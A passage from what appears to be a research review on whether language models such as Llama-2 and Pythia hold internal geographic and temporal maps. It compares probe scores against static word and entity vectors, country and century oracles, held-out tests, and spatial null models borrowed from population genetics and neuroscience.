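Using entity vectors instead of word averages closes most of the gap in R². Entity vectors match Pythia on places and score higher on year of death, where their difference from Llama-2 could be chance. Spelling can't explain much of their score, as it might for word averages, because each vector is tied to an article rather than a string of letters. They are the best evidence so far that fixed associations can support a high probe score.

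Pythia and the entity vectors have the same R² on places, yet Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so one town placed on the wrong continent counts as much as many small misses. With equal R², Pythia must be placing more names accurately but also getting more of them badly wrong. We would expect this pattern if Pythia's activations usually encode the right place but sometimes encode another with the same name.

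Switching from word vectors to entity vectors in Wikipedia2Vec has a similar effect. It raises R² by 0.13 to 0.18 but reduces the typical error by only 15 percent. Knowing which place is meant seems to prevent the worst errors without making the map much more precise. The median error with entity vectors is still 2,448 km, about the distance from London to Moscow, compared with 758 km for Llama-2, about the distance from London to Zurich. It is therefore reasonable to say that static vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B on R² and on dates, but not on the precision of the map.

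The comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways. Each entity vector already represents a known place, whereas a language model has to work out from a few tokens which place is meant. Wikipedia2Vec also learns from English Wikipedia, the source of Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the referent is known, rather than as a fair comparison with the network.

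Names with entity vectors are also easier to probe. Entity vectors exist for 89 percent of the places but only 63 percent of the historical figures. On places without one, Llama-2's R² drops from about 0.9 to 0.7. Scores for the word averages drop by similar amounts, so the ranking is probably sound, but the scores in the table are too high to represent the full dataset.

### Subtracting what the static vectors predict

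Two representations can have similar scores and still contain different information. Barenholtz tested for overlap by removing from the activations everything that the static vectors could predict. Write $A$ for the matrix of activations and $S$ for the matrix of averaged word vectors. A ridge regression on the training names finds the matrix $B$ that best predicts $A$ from $S$, and this splits the activations into two parts:

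$$A = SB + (A - SB).$$

The first part is a linear function of the static vectors. The second part, the residual, is what they leave unexplained. Barenholtz trained a new probe on the residual alone:

| Model and target | R², full activations | R², residual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.76–0.79 | 0.20–0.29 |
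| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 |

The ranges for the residual span the results from the different static embeddings. The part Barenholtz removed accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but removing it eliminated most of the probe's score.

Barenholtz ran two null tests to help interpret the drop. The variance-matched null removed random directions until the same third of the variance was gone, to check whether any removal of that size would ruin the probe. The shuffled null repeated the original removal with the static vectors assigned to the wrong names, to check whether the regression, which has many weights and could fit noise, strips out location by accident. Neither null changed the probe's score much, so the loss depends on what the static vectors contain about each particular name.

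The result is less informative than it looks, however, because the size of the drop follows almost entirely from scores that were already known. In ordinary least squares with plenty of data, the residual is uncorrelated with the static vectors, so their contributions to R² simply add up:

$$R^2_{\text{residual}} = R^2_{\text{both together}} - R^2_{\text{static}}.$$

Barenholtz also found that appending the static vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so subtracting the static score from the activation score gives a good estimate of the residual. For Llama-2 and latitude, the estimate is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 with GloVe and 0.88 − 0.54 = 0.34 with Word2Vec. For longitude, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.31. The measured residuals range from 0.27 to 0.39.

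A network with a perfect internal map, storing latitude along a single direction, would fail this test in much the same way as Llama-2 does. GloVe predicts about half the variance in latitude, so subtracting its prediction would remove about half of that direction's variance and lower the probe's R² from 1 to about 0.5. The removal does show that the static vectors contain almost no linearly readable information about location that Llama-2 lacks, but it cannot show that Llama-2's geography consists of word associations. Barenholtz also cautions that both representations carry information about which country a place is in, which alone could produce the overlap.

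### What the baseline leaves open

Averaged word vectors ignore word order, mix up people who share a surname, and come from embeddings that may not be the best available for geography. A better static method could score higher, so a language model's lead over GloVe is an upper estimate of its lead over word associations in general. Its lead over entity vectors may instead be an underestimate, because entity vectors have advantages that a language model lacks.

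The comparison also covers only small models. The largest Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and a larger model might have a different kind of lead over static embeddings. Barenholtz recommends running the baseline against larger models, which would be easy for anyone with access to their activations.

If a probe on static embeddings matched one on the language model exactly, that would show that the geographic information could have come from text statistics, but not that the model has no map. A language model would have to build any internal map from text, and static vectors summarise the same kind of text, so both would contain some of the same geographic information. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2's advantage over static embeddings might come from a map, but it might also come from richer associations and better identification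 of which place a name refers to.

Barenholtz also applied this control to published work on pain and emotion. Averaged word vectors ranked a sentence about pain above a matched control sentence 85 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent for 25 language models. The averaged vectors also identified the correct emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 percent of stories written without naming the emotion.

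Barenholtz proposes that anyone who reports a probe result should also report the static embeddings' score on the same items, and describe how large the model's advantage is and what it consists of. Garg's formula can express the size of the advantage if entity vectors replace spelling as the baseline. By this measure, Llama-2-7B closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score on places, but only a tenth of it on year of death. Much of the advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which a model could do without a map or a timeline.

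## Separating coordinates from country and century membership

A linear probe could produce a map from activations that record only which country each place is in, because the probe would learn where each country is from the coordinates used to train it. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem themselves, and they expect Llama-2 to have a nearly independent yes-or-no feature for every country.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature presence-coding if it records whether something is true, such as whether a place is in Norway, and value-coding if it records a quantity, such as latitude. They trained a small network that seems to have value-coding features. Given two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States, it had to output the direction from one to the other, which is easy to work out by subtracting coordinates. Each pair appeared only once, so the network had no pattern of co-occurrence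 to learn from. A linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the locations of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98 percent. It fell to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the coordinates in its vectors, and to 22 percent when they removed only the coordinates.

Their definition would not distinguish coordinates from country membership in Llama-2, though. It counts a feature as value-coding if a weighted sum of the activations approximates the quantity, and a set of country features also meets that condition.

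### What a country label is worth

Take four cities, two in a country on the equator at latitudes −5 and 5, and two in a northern country at 35 and 45. The mean latitude is 20, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,700. A probe that can tell only which country a city is in predicts 0, 0, 40 and 40. Each prediction is off by 5 degrees, so the squared errors add up to 100 and R² is 1 − 100/1,700, or 0.94. The next table compares this probe with two that also distinguish the cities within each country:

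| Predictions | R² | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 40, 40 | 0.94 | none |
| −1, 1, 39, 41 | 0.96 | correct |
| 1, −1, 41, 39 | 0.92 | reversed |

Getting the order right in both countries adds 0.02 to the score, and getting it backwards costs about as much.

Barenholtz measured how well a group label alone predicts location or year of death in the real data. The test used an oracle, which receives each item's true country or century and predicts that group's average in the training data. The country oracle reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for a probe on Llama-2-7B. The century oracle reaches 1.00 after rounding, because deaths in one century are at most 100 years apart and the dataset covers nearly 2,800 years. Even a label with three values (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) gives 0.80 for year of death, slightly more than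 Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

The oracle has an unfair advantage because it is given the country, which a language model has to work out from the name. It is meant to show how little of the score depends on anything finer than the country. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removes all differences between predictions within a country, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same for centuries raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the variation in Llama-2's predictions within a country or century is therefore error.

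### Order within countries and centuries

Within-group correlation removes the group's contribution from the score. Barenholtz subtracts each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates the remainders across all countries. A predictor with only country information scores 0. Llama-2-7B scores 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while averaged GloVe vectors score 0.06 and 0.05. When the groups are centuries, none of the word averages or language models in this comparison scores above 0.12.

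These numbers look low, but a real map with large errors would also give a low correlation, so the question is how low. Suppose that a model has each item's true position plus a random error, which is equally large everywhere and unrelated to the position. If $w$ is the share of the target's variance that lies within groups, the expected within-group correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + (1-R^2)/R^2}}.$$

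The term $(1-R^2)/R^2$ is the variance of the error, relative to that of the target, that would produce the observed R². The oracle scores give $w$ as about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude, and Barenholtz reports a figure for centuries that makes it 0.004 for year of death. The table sets the correlations expected from an evenly blurred map or timeline beside the measured ones:

| Representation | Latitude, expected / measured | Longitude, expected / measured | Year of death, expected / measured |
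|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For year of death, the measured correlations are almost exactly those that a timeline with noisy dates would produce. Barenholtz is right that no representation orders people meaningfully within centuries, but Llama-2's median error is 95 years, and no representation with an error that large could do so. The low correlation within centuries is therefore not evidence that the model sorts people into centuries instead of placing them on a timeline.

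For places, by contrast, all three representations order locations within countries less well than an evenly blurred map would, and GloVe has the largest proportional shortfall. The calculation is rough, since errors are surely larger for some countries than for others, but we would expect this shortfall if the probes rely heavily on country membership. It also makes sense that countries matter more than centuries, because crossing a national border often changes the language, institutions and surnames in the surrounding text, whereas little changes at the turn of a century such as 1700.

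The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained only on US places give a higher estimate of order within a country. For Llama-2-7B, the R² was 0.80, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. The world probe's 0.35 therefore understates what the activations contain, at least for a country that English text covers well. However, the model might have a feature for each state, so the US probe could be relying on state membership rather than coordinates. Barenholtz did not analyse the US dataset, so there is no published state oracle to compare with.

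### Removing the country from the activations

Ordering places correctly within countries does little to reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world, because at least 96 percent of the variance it has to explain is between countries. Barenholtz therefore removed country membership from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The removal used the same regression as for static vectors, but with each place represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 for its country. The same method works for people, with centuries in place of countries.

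The removal took out a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, and less than 4 percent for people. The new probes' R² was at most 0.01 for every target. But their order within countries was much better than before:

| Llama-2-7B activations | Within-country r, latitude | Within-country r, longitude | Within-century r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Group removed | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
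| Group and static vectors removed | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Group and random directions removed | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

An R² of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.55 are compatible. A probe that predicted latitude perfectly within every country, but had no information about where each country is, would have an R² of only 0.04. A correlation of 0.55 captures 0.55², or 30 percent, of that, which is about 0.01. The new probe does better within countries because it no longer has to separate them from one another.

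This result suggests that the activations record something finer than country membership, because a single weighted sum of them puts places in rough north–south order within countries all over the world. Barenholtz emphasises the lower figures from the complete activations and describes every representation as ordering places poorly within countries. But the refitted probe's results suggest that the poor ordering is partly due to how the first probe was trained.

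Averaged word vectors contain some of this finer structure, but not most of it. In the third row of the table, Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond country or century. The control in the last row removes the same amount of variance in random directions. Comparing the squared correlations in these two rows shows that about 73 percent of the explained variance in latitude and 56 percent in longitude survives the removal of the static vectors. Entity vectors might account for more, since they order places within countries better than word averages do. For year of death, almost none of the explained variance survives.

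Human geneticists had a similar argument about whether genetic variation forms groups or gradients. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005), in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, defended an earlier finding that a clustering algorithm, given people's genes but not their origins, sorts them into groups that match the major regions of the world. Critics had suggested that genes vary smoothly and that the clusters came from uneven sampling. Using 993 genetic markers from 1,048 people, Rosenberg and colleagues found that evenness of sampling made little difference to how clearly people fell into clusters. Genetic distance rose smoothly with geographic distance, with a small extra jump for most pairs of populations separated by a barrier such as an ocean or the Himalayas.

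The same comparison would work for activations. If two towns 200 km apart in the same country have more similar activations than two towns 200 km apart on opposite sides of a border, the difference measures the effect of the border. The decline in similarity with distance inside one country measures geographic structure finer than country membership. A language model's activations could easily show both a border effect and a decline with distance.

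### Holding out countries and centuries

If Llama-2 represented location only with a separate feature for each country, a probe trained without any Norwegian places would have no useful weight for the Norway feature and would put every Norwegian place at about the same point, near the average of the other places. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data, and one state, borough, century, decade or year in the other datasets.

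They scored the results by proximity error, the share of all predictions that fall closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. These are the averages for Llama-2-70B:

| Dataset | Group held out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
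| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubles for countries but stays far below 0.5. For boroughs, the error is close to what guessing would give. Larger models generalise to new countries no better than smaller ones, with held-out errors of 0.170 for the 7B model, 0.156 for the 13B and 0.164 for the 70B.

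Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show that the probe placed most held-out countries in the right direction from the average of the training data, but not at the right distance. They call this weak evidence that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorises how to convert them into degrees. The result counts against completely separate country features, but they concede that features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. For example, the probe could learn to use a Scandinavia feature from Swedish and Danish places, and would then place Norwegian ones in the north even if the network contained no coordinates.

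Leaving a century out of training makes almost no difference. This is strong evidence against separate century features and agrees with the within-century correlations. It is weaker evidence for an internal timeline, because probes on static vectors can also estimate dates in a period left out of training. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2-7B and 183 years with GloVe. Answering "1400" for everyone would give an error of about 307 years. Vocabulary changes gradually, so a probe trained on the periods before and after can estimate dates in the one between them.

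### Why a good map can fail on a new continent

Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and every representation then predicted coordinates worse than guessing the average would. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89, and entity vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas held out, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error was 152 degrees.

This might seem to refute the idea of an internal map, but a linear probe can fail in this way on a perfect one. Karkada and colleagues describe maps in these models as "curved sheets", and curvature causes trouble when a probe has to predict positions outside its training range. Suppose that a model represents position $\theta$ along a line by a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Every position has its own point, and equal steps along the line are equal steps along the circle. Now fit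 a linear probe to positions spread evenly between −60 and 60 degrees. The best fit is

$$\hat\theta = 63.9^\circ \times \sin\theta,$$

with an R² of 0.997 over that range. Outside it, the same probe gives these predictions:

| True position | Predicted position |
|---|---|
| 90° | 64° |
| 120° | 55° |
| 150° | 32° |

The predictions are much too low and in reverse order, so R² on the new positions is far below zero. The error comes from the straight-line readout, which was fitted only to the part of the circle covered by the training data and doesn't account for how the circle bends beyond it.

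Some of the errors by continent could come from having to predict beyond the range of the training data. The Americas lie west of nearly all the other places in the dataset, and their longitudes are among the worst predicted. Asia's latitudes mostly overlap with those of other continents, and Llama-2's median error on them is only 6.5 degrees. But Asia's longitudes lie between Europe's and Oceania's, and Llama-2 still misses them by 70 degrees, so extrapolation can't be the whole problem. The model may also lack a consistent east–west direction across continents.

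The choice of probe also matters with other kinds of data. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, especially in a model trained on shortest-path routes. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) predicted the locations of farms from vectors computed from Earth observations, leaving out one country at a time. For one set of vectors, the mean error for Spain was 633 km with ordinary linear regression and 232 km with a small neural network. For Romania, the regression did better, with a mean error of 884 km compared with 1,515 km for the network, though the data included only two Romanian farms.

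A model with a good map could therefore easily fail a test on a held-out continent, and static vectors fail it too, so failure is weak evidence about which account is right, though success would be impressive. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* describes a less drastic method used in ecology, which removes only the training points within a set distance of each test point. Applied to towns, this would prevent the probe from relying on a town's close neighbours to locate it, while leaving places on every side for the probe to learn from.

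### Cities, lakes and buildings

A latitude probe could also be a sum of several unrelated directions, one for the latitudes of cities, another for the latitudes of lakes, and so on. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out one type of item at a time. The proximity error for Llama-2-70B rose only modestly for US places, from 0.173 to 0.203, and for New York City places, from 0.266 to 0.322, as it did for world places. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures.

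The error rose more for headlines, from 0.144 to 0.219, and most for art and entertainment, from 0.159 to 0.271. There, the predictions for a new type of work were still in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the error to a shift in the dates, since songs, films and books are spread differently over the years.

The results show that places of different types share much of their location information, but not whether that information consists of coordinates or country membership. A feature for being in Norway could apply equally to a Norwegian city and a Norwegian lake, so a probe that relied entirely on country features would pass this test.

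### Regions within regions

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents geography as "a discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than as a list of countries or pairs of coordinates. The network would have reference points at several scales and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. For example, it might represent Bergen by combining points for northern Europe, Norway and Norway's west coast. Larger models would have more points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities.

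This would explain most of the results so far. Country-level reference points would account for the high R², and regional ones for the order that remains after country membership is removed. A held-out country would land in roughly the right direction because it shares its larger region with other countries, while a held-out continent would share much less with the others. The weights determine how much the mesh resembles a map. If each weight is 0 or 1, the mesh is only a nested set of categories, but if the weights vary smoothly with a place's position between reference points, the network has something close to coordinates.

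Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking for the mesh with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Features of roughly the right kind exist. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists one that responds most to *Nottingham*, *Leicester*, *Lancashire*, *Yorkshire* and *Gloucestershire*. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents. However, the main directions within that group separate cities from countries, so the group may represent the type of place more than its location. Neither example shows whether the features combine with smoothly varying weights.

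Even a clear hierarchy of regions might come from word co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory of word vectors from lines and maps to trees. A small case shows the idea. Take two towns in each of two countries. Let each town have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other town in its country and 0.25 with the towns abroad:

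$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. The next eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), has eigenvalue 1 and separates the countries. The last two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), have eigenvalue 0.5 and separate the towns within each country. The split between countries comes first because towns in the same country are more similar than towns in different countries.

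Nava and Wyart prove a general version for trees in which every branch splits in two. If the similarity between two words is positive, depends only on the number of steps between them on the tree, and falls with each step, the leading components separate the largest branches before the smaller ones. They tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, with *owl* under *bird* and *bird* under *animal*. Word vectors built from co-occurrence and the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next token both matched the predicted components much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels.

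These Gemma vectors are fixed for each token, so the experiment doesn't cover activations, which depend on context. The trees also came from categories of meaning, not geography. But towns, provinces and countries form a tree too, and names on nearby branches probably appear together more often. If researchers find the mesh, they will still have to show that it is more than a summary of such associations.

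Testing whether a probe can order places within a held-out country could help distinguish a tree from coordinates. In the example with four towns, the component that orders one country's towns is unrelated to the one that orders the other's, so a probe trained on the first country could not order the towns in the second. With coordinates, a northward direction learned in one country would also work in others, unless the map curves too much between them. Gurnee and Tegmark report prediction errors for held-out places, as does Barenholtz, but neither paper gives the within-country correlation for a country excluded from the probe's training data.

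## Null models that keep nearby places similar

To judge whether a probe score is surprising, researchers need to know what score to expect from a model without a map. They usually estimate this by randomly shuffling the coordinates among the towns, refitting the probe, and repeating this many times. If the probe scores higher on the real coordinates than on nearly all the shuffled ones, the result counts as statistically significant.

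Almost any representation of places will pass a test against shuffled coordinates. Shuffling might pair Bergen's activation with Nairobi's coordinates and Oslo's with Lima's, so neighbouring towns no longer have similar targets. The shuffled scores show what to expect if activations were unrelated to location. Both sides of the dispute agree that nearby towns tend to have similar activations, but they disagree about whether the model also has an internal map. A useful null model has to preserve the similarity between neighbours, called spatial autocorrelation, and exclude only the internal map.

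### How shuffling exaggerates the evidence

Take 1,000 towns evenly spaced along a road and two unrelated quantities that both vary smoothly along it. Suppose that each quantity has a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$ between neighbouring towns and $\rho^k$ between towns $k$ steps apart. If the towns were independent, the correlation between the two quantities would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. Because neighbours are alike, its variance is actually about

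$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \rho^{2|k|} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The second fraction is 19.5, so the 1,000 towns give only as much information as about 51 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the correlation is 0.14. In a shuffling test at the 5 percent level, any correlation beyond ±0.06 would count as significant. The correlation between the two unrelated quantities would fall outside that range about two-thirds of the time.

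Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated the same problem with a decoder much like a linear probe. The firing rates of ten neurons drifted slowly over 200 trials, and a behavioural variable such as running speed drifted independently of them. A linear regression predicted the behaviour from the neurons almost perfectly, and the standard significance test gave a false positive in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation methods, which test on held-out trials, also gave up to 100 percent false positives, and a random split of place names has the same weakness.

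Shuffling the location labels is still a valid test of the modest claim that activations are related to location, but it takes another test to establish how they are related. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually* (Re, Tosato and colleagues, 2022) defends the same two steps in a dispute over whether attention rises and falls rhythmically. Replying to a critic, it argues that shuffling the time points cleanly tests whether the data have any structure in time, and that researchers can then separate the rhythmic part from the rest by modelling the spectrum.

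### Control tasks and untrained networks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for a different worry, that the probe might learn the task by itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In ELMo, an early language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second, so the control changed which layer looked better.

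Control tasks are informative when the same words appear in the training and test data, as they do in part-of-speech tagging. In Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, the test names are mostly new to the probe, and testing on held-out names already rules out memorisation. No probe can predict a random number assigned to Bergen from those assigned to other towns. The control score would therefore be about zero, so the selectivity would be about equal to the original R².

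An untrained network with random weights is a more useful control. It gives similar activations to names that share tokens, so its score shows how much of the result comes from spelling and the network's architecture. The untrained network in the Manhattan experiment reached an R² of about 0.5. But an untrained network hasn't learned anything from text, so a trained model that beats it might have learned either word associations or a map.

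Barenholtz's two null tests for the removal of static vectors, one with random directions and one with shuffled names, also ignore distance. A third test could swap static vectors only among places in the same region. If removing the swapped vectors lowered the probe's score nearly as much as removing the real ones, the static vectors and activations would share mostly regional vocabulary and little about individual places.

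### Scoring the resemblance between genes and maps

Geneticists have used shuffling too. In *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography*, Wang, Zöllner and Rosenberg (2012) measured how closely PCA plots of human genes match geographic maps in six regions. They used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rescales, rotates and if necessary reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another. The similarity score is $\sqrt{1-D}$, where $D$ is the remaining sum of squared distances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

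| Region | Populations | Similarity score | Variance in first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 53 | 0.705 | 10.9% |
| Europe | 37 | 0.780 | 0.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23 | 0.790 | 2.0% |
| Asia | 44 | 0.849 | 6.3% |
| East Asia | 23 | 0.640 | 2.6% |
| Central and South Asia | 18 | 0.737 | 2.9% |

Wang and colleagues then shuffled the populations' locations 100,000 times. In five regions no shuffled map matched the real score, and in East Asia only 0.038 percent did. As they explain, the test is against the hypothesis that genes have no geographic pattern at all. Even a fairly poor map can therefore give a significant result. For example, adding the four hunter-gatherer populations and the nomadic Mbororo Fulani, which the African sample leaves out, lowers the score from 0.790 to 0.548, which is still significant.

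The result for Asia is a reason to interpret high scores cautiously. The Himalayas are a major barrier to migration, so Wang and colleagues expected them to make the plot less like the map. But Asia had the highest score of all, and the two sides of the mountains scored lower when analysed separately. The barrier may have raised the score, because a large genetic difference between west and east puts most populations in the correct half of the map. Differences between countries could raise a language model's score in the same way.

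Individual misplacements can be more informative than the overall score. The Xibo live in north-western China but group genetically with populations from the north-east. Historical records explain the mismatch: the Xibo moved west in 1764. Using their earlier home as their location raises the East Asian score from 0.640 to 0.654. Geneticists could recognise the mismatch as a sign of migration because they expected neighbouring populations to be genetically similar.

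### Taking distance as the expectation

Several methods build that expectation into the analysis. Frichot and colleagues developed spatial factor analysis, a version of PCA that accounts for isolation by distance before looking for components. Write $G_{i\ell}$ for the genotype of individual $i$ at site $\ell$. The model is

$$G_{i\ell} = U_i^\top V_\ell + \epsilon_{i\ell}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_{i\ell}, \epsilon_{j\ell}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(X_i, X_j)}{\theta}\right),$$

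where $U_i$ holds the individual's scores on a few components, $V_\ell$ holds the weights for the site, and $d(X_i, X_j)$ is the squared distance between two individuals' locations. Ordinary PCA treats the errors $\epsilon$ as independent, so the similarity between neighbours has to show up in the components. Here the errors of neighbours are correlated, and the components only need to explain what distance leaves over. The parameter $\theta$ sets how far the correlation reaches.

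To fit the model, Frichot and colleagues multiply the data by a matrix that cancels the expected correlation between neighbours, find the leading components of the result, and convert them back. They tested the method on simulated populations arranged along a line in two halves of 50 demes (local groups), sampling one individual from each deme. In one simulation, migrants moved freely between the halves, and PCA gave the usual waves. As $\theta$ increased from 0.1 to 0.3 times the average distance between sites, the waves in the spatial components disappeared one at a time, fastest first, until all three components were flat and isolation by distance accounted for the whole pattern.

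In the other simulation, the two halves had long since stopped exchanging migrants. PCA still gave a horseshoe, and the only sign of the barrier was a jump in the middle of the first component. Spatial factor analysis removed the horseshoe and showed two separate clusters.

The choice of $\theta$ is a weakness of the method. Frichot and colleagues picked the value that best separated the groups on either side of the barrier, which requires knowing where the barrier is. This matters less in the simulations, because the value they picked, 0.32, is close to the one that flattened everything when there was no barrier. It matters more in their analysis of 418 people from 27 Asian populations, where they used 0.01, which corrects only for similarity over short distances. In that analysis, PCA gave a horseshoe and their method gave two clusters, one Central Asian and one East Asian.

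A method can also create the clusters it finds. Engelhardt and Stephens (2010), in *Analysis of Population Structure*, showed that PCA and the standard clustering models both approximate the genetic data by a product of two smaller matrices, under different restrictions. For simulated populations on a line with no barrier, PCA describes each individual as the average plus some amount of a gradient, while a clustering model uses a mixture of two sources, one at each end of the line. On a square, the clustering model needs four sources, one for each corner. Their own method, sparse factor analysis, favours descriptions in which each individual draws on few sources. When Frichot and colleagues applied it to a population without barriers, it produced clusters.

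Sparse autoencoders are designed to describe activations using few features at a time, so one trained on activations that vary smoothly across the map might well divide the map into regions. Finding an autoencoder feature for the English Midlands is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself divides places into regions.

Bradburd, Coop and Ralph (2018), in *Inferring Continuous and Discrete Population Genetic Structure Across Space*, offer a way to measure clusters and distance together. Their program, conStruct, describes each sample as a mixture of layers. Two samples drawn entirely from layer $k$ have the covariance

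$$G^{(k)}_{ij} = \alpha_0 \exp\!\left(-(\alpha_D D_{ij})^{\alpha_2}\right) + \phi,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them and each layer has its own values for the other symbols. The first term falls with distance, and $\phi$ is what members of the layer share however far apart they live. Setting $\alpha_0$ to zero turns the layers into ordinary clusters. Researchers can then compare versions with and without the distance term, and with different numbers of layers, by fitting them to 90 percent of the genetic sites and checking how well they predict the rest.

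Bradburd and colleagues simulated a single population on a grid of 36 demes. Without a distance term, their model divided the population into clusters that didn't exist. ADMIXTURE, a widely used clustering program, selected seven clusters, the most they allowed. With the distance term, one layer of the model explained nearly all the covariance, even when seven were available.

In real data, including the distance term changed the inferred history. Earlier studies of American black bears had put those from Alaska and British Columbia in a separate cluster and inferred that they had survived the last ice age in their own refuge. Bradburd and colleagues found two main layers, one mostly west of the Rocky Mountains and one to the east that also includes Alaska. Distance could account for the difference between Alaskan and eastern bears. The method still separated groups when distance alone didn't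 explain their differences. It kept two species of poplar apart where their ranges overlap, and split one of them at a gap in its range along the Canadian coast.

The same analysis would suit activations. Places would replace bears, the numbers in each activation would replace genetic sites, and countries could perhaps serve as the layers. The analysis would show whether country membership explains anything that distance doesn't. The numbers in an activation are far from independent, so the cross-validation would need care.

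EEMS (estimated effective migration surfaces) looks for barriers instead of clusters. It covers the habitat with a grid in which each point exchanges migrants only with its neighbours, then adjusts the migration rates until the expected genetic differences match the observed ones. Low rates mark areas where genetic similarity falls unusually fast with distance. Peter, Petkova and Novembre (2019), in *Genetic Landscapes Reveal How Human Genetic Diversity Aligns with Geography*, used these surfaces to separate local patterns of human differentiation from the general decline in similarity with distance.

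*Fast and flexible estimation of effective migration surfaces* (Marcus, Ha and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster version. It starts with a single migration rate for the whole map, then lets each link in the grid have its own rate, with a penalty for differences between adjacent links. The penalty is set by how well the model predicts gene frequencies at locations left out of the fit. In simulations with uniform migration, this procedure led to a heavy penalty, which keeps the rates nearly equal. When migration was ten times lower in the middle of the map and every location had samples, it led to a much lighter penalty, and the barrier appeared in the estimated map.

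A surface of this kind for a language model would show where activations change unusually fast between neighbouring towns, perhaps along a language border, but not why. In genetics, a thinly populated strip of land and an old split between two populations can produce the same apparent barrier.

### Phantom oscillations in recordings of the brain

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with PCA, because neural signals change gradually over time. Shinn showed that PCA of smooth signals produces "phantom oscillations", components that oscillate even when nothing in the data does. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

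Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response $z(t)$, scaled by its own factor $a_i$ and shifted by its own small delay $\tau_i$:

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

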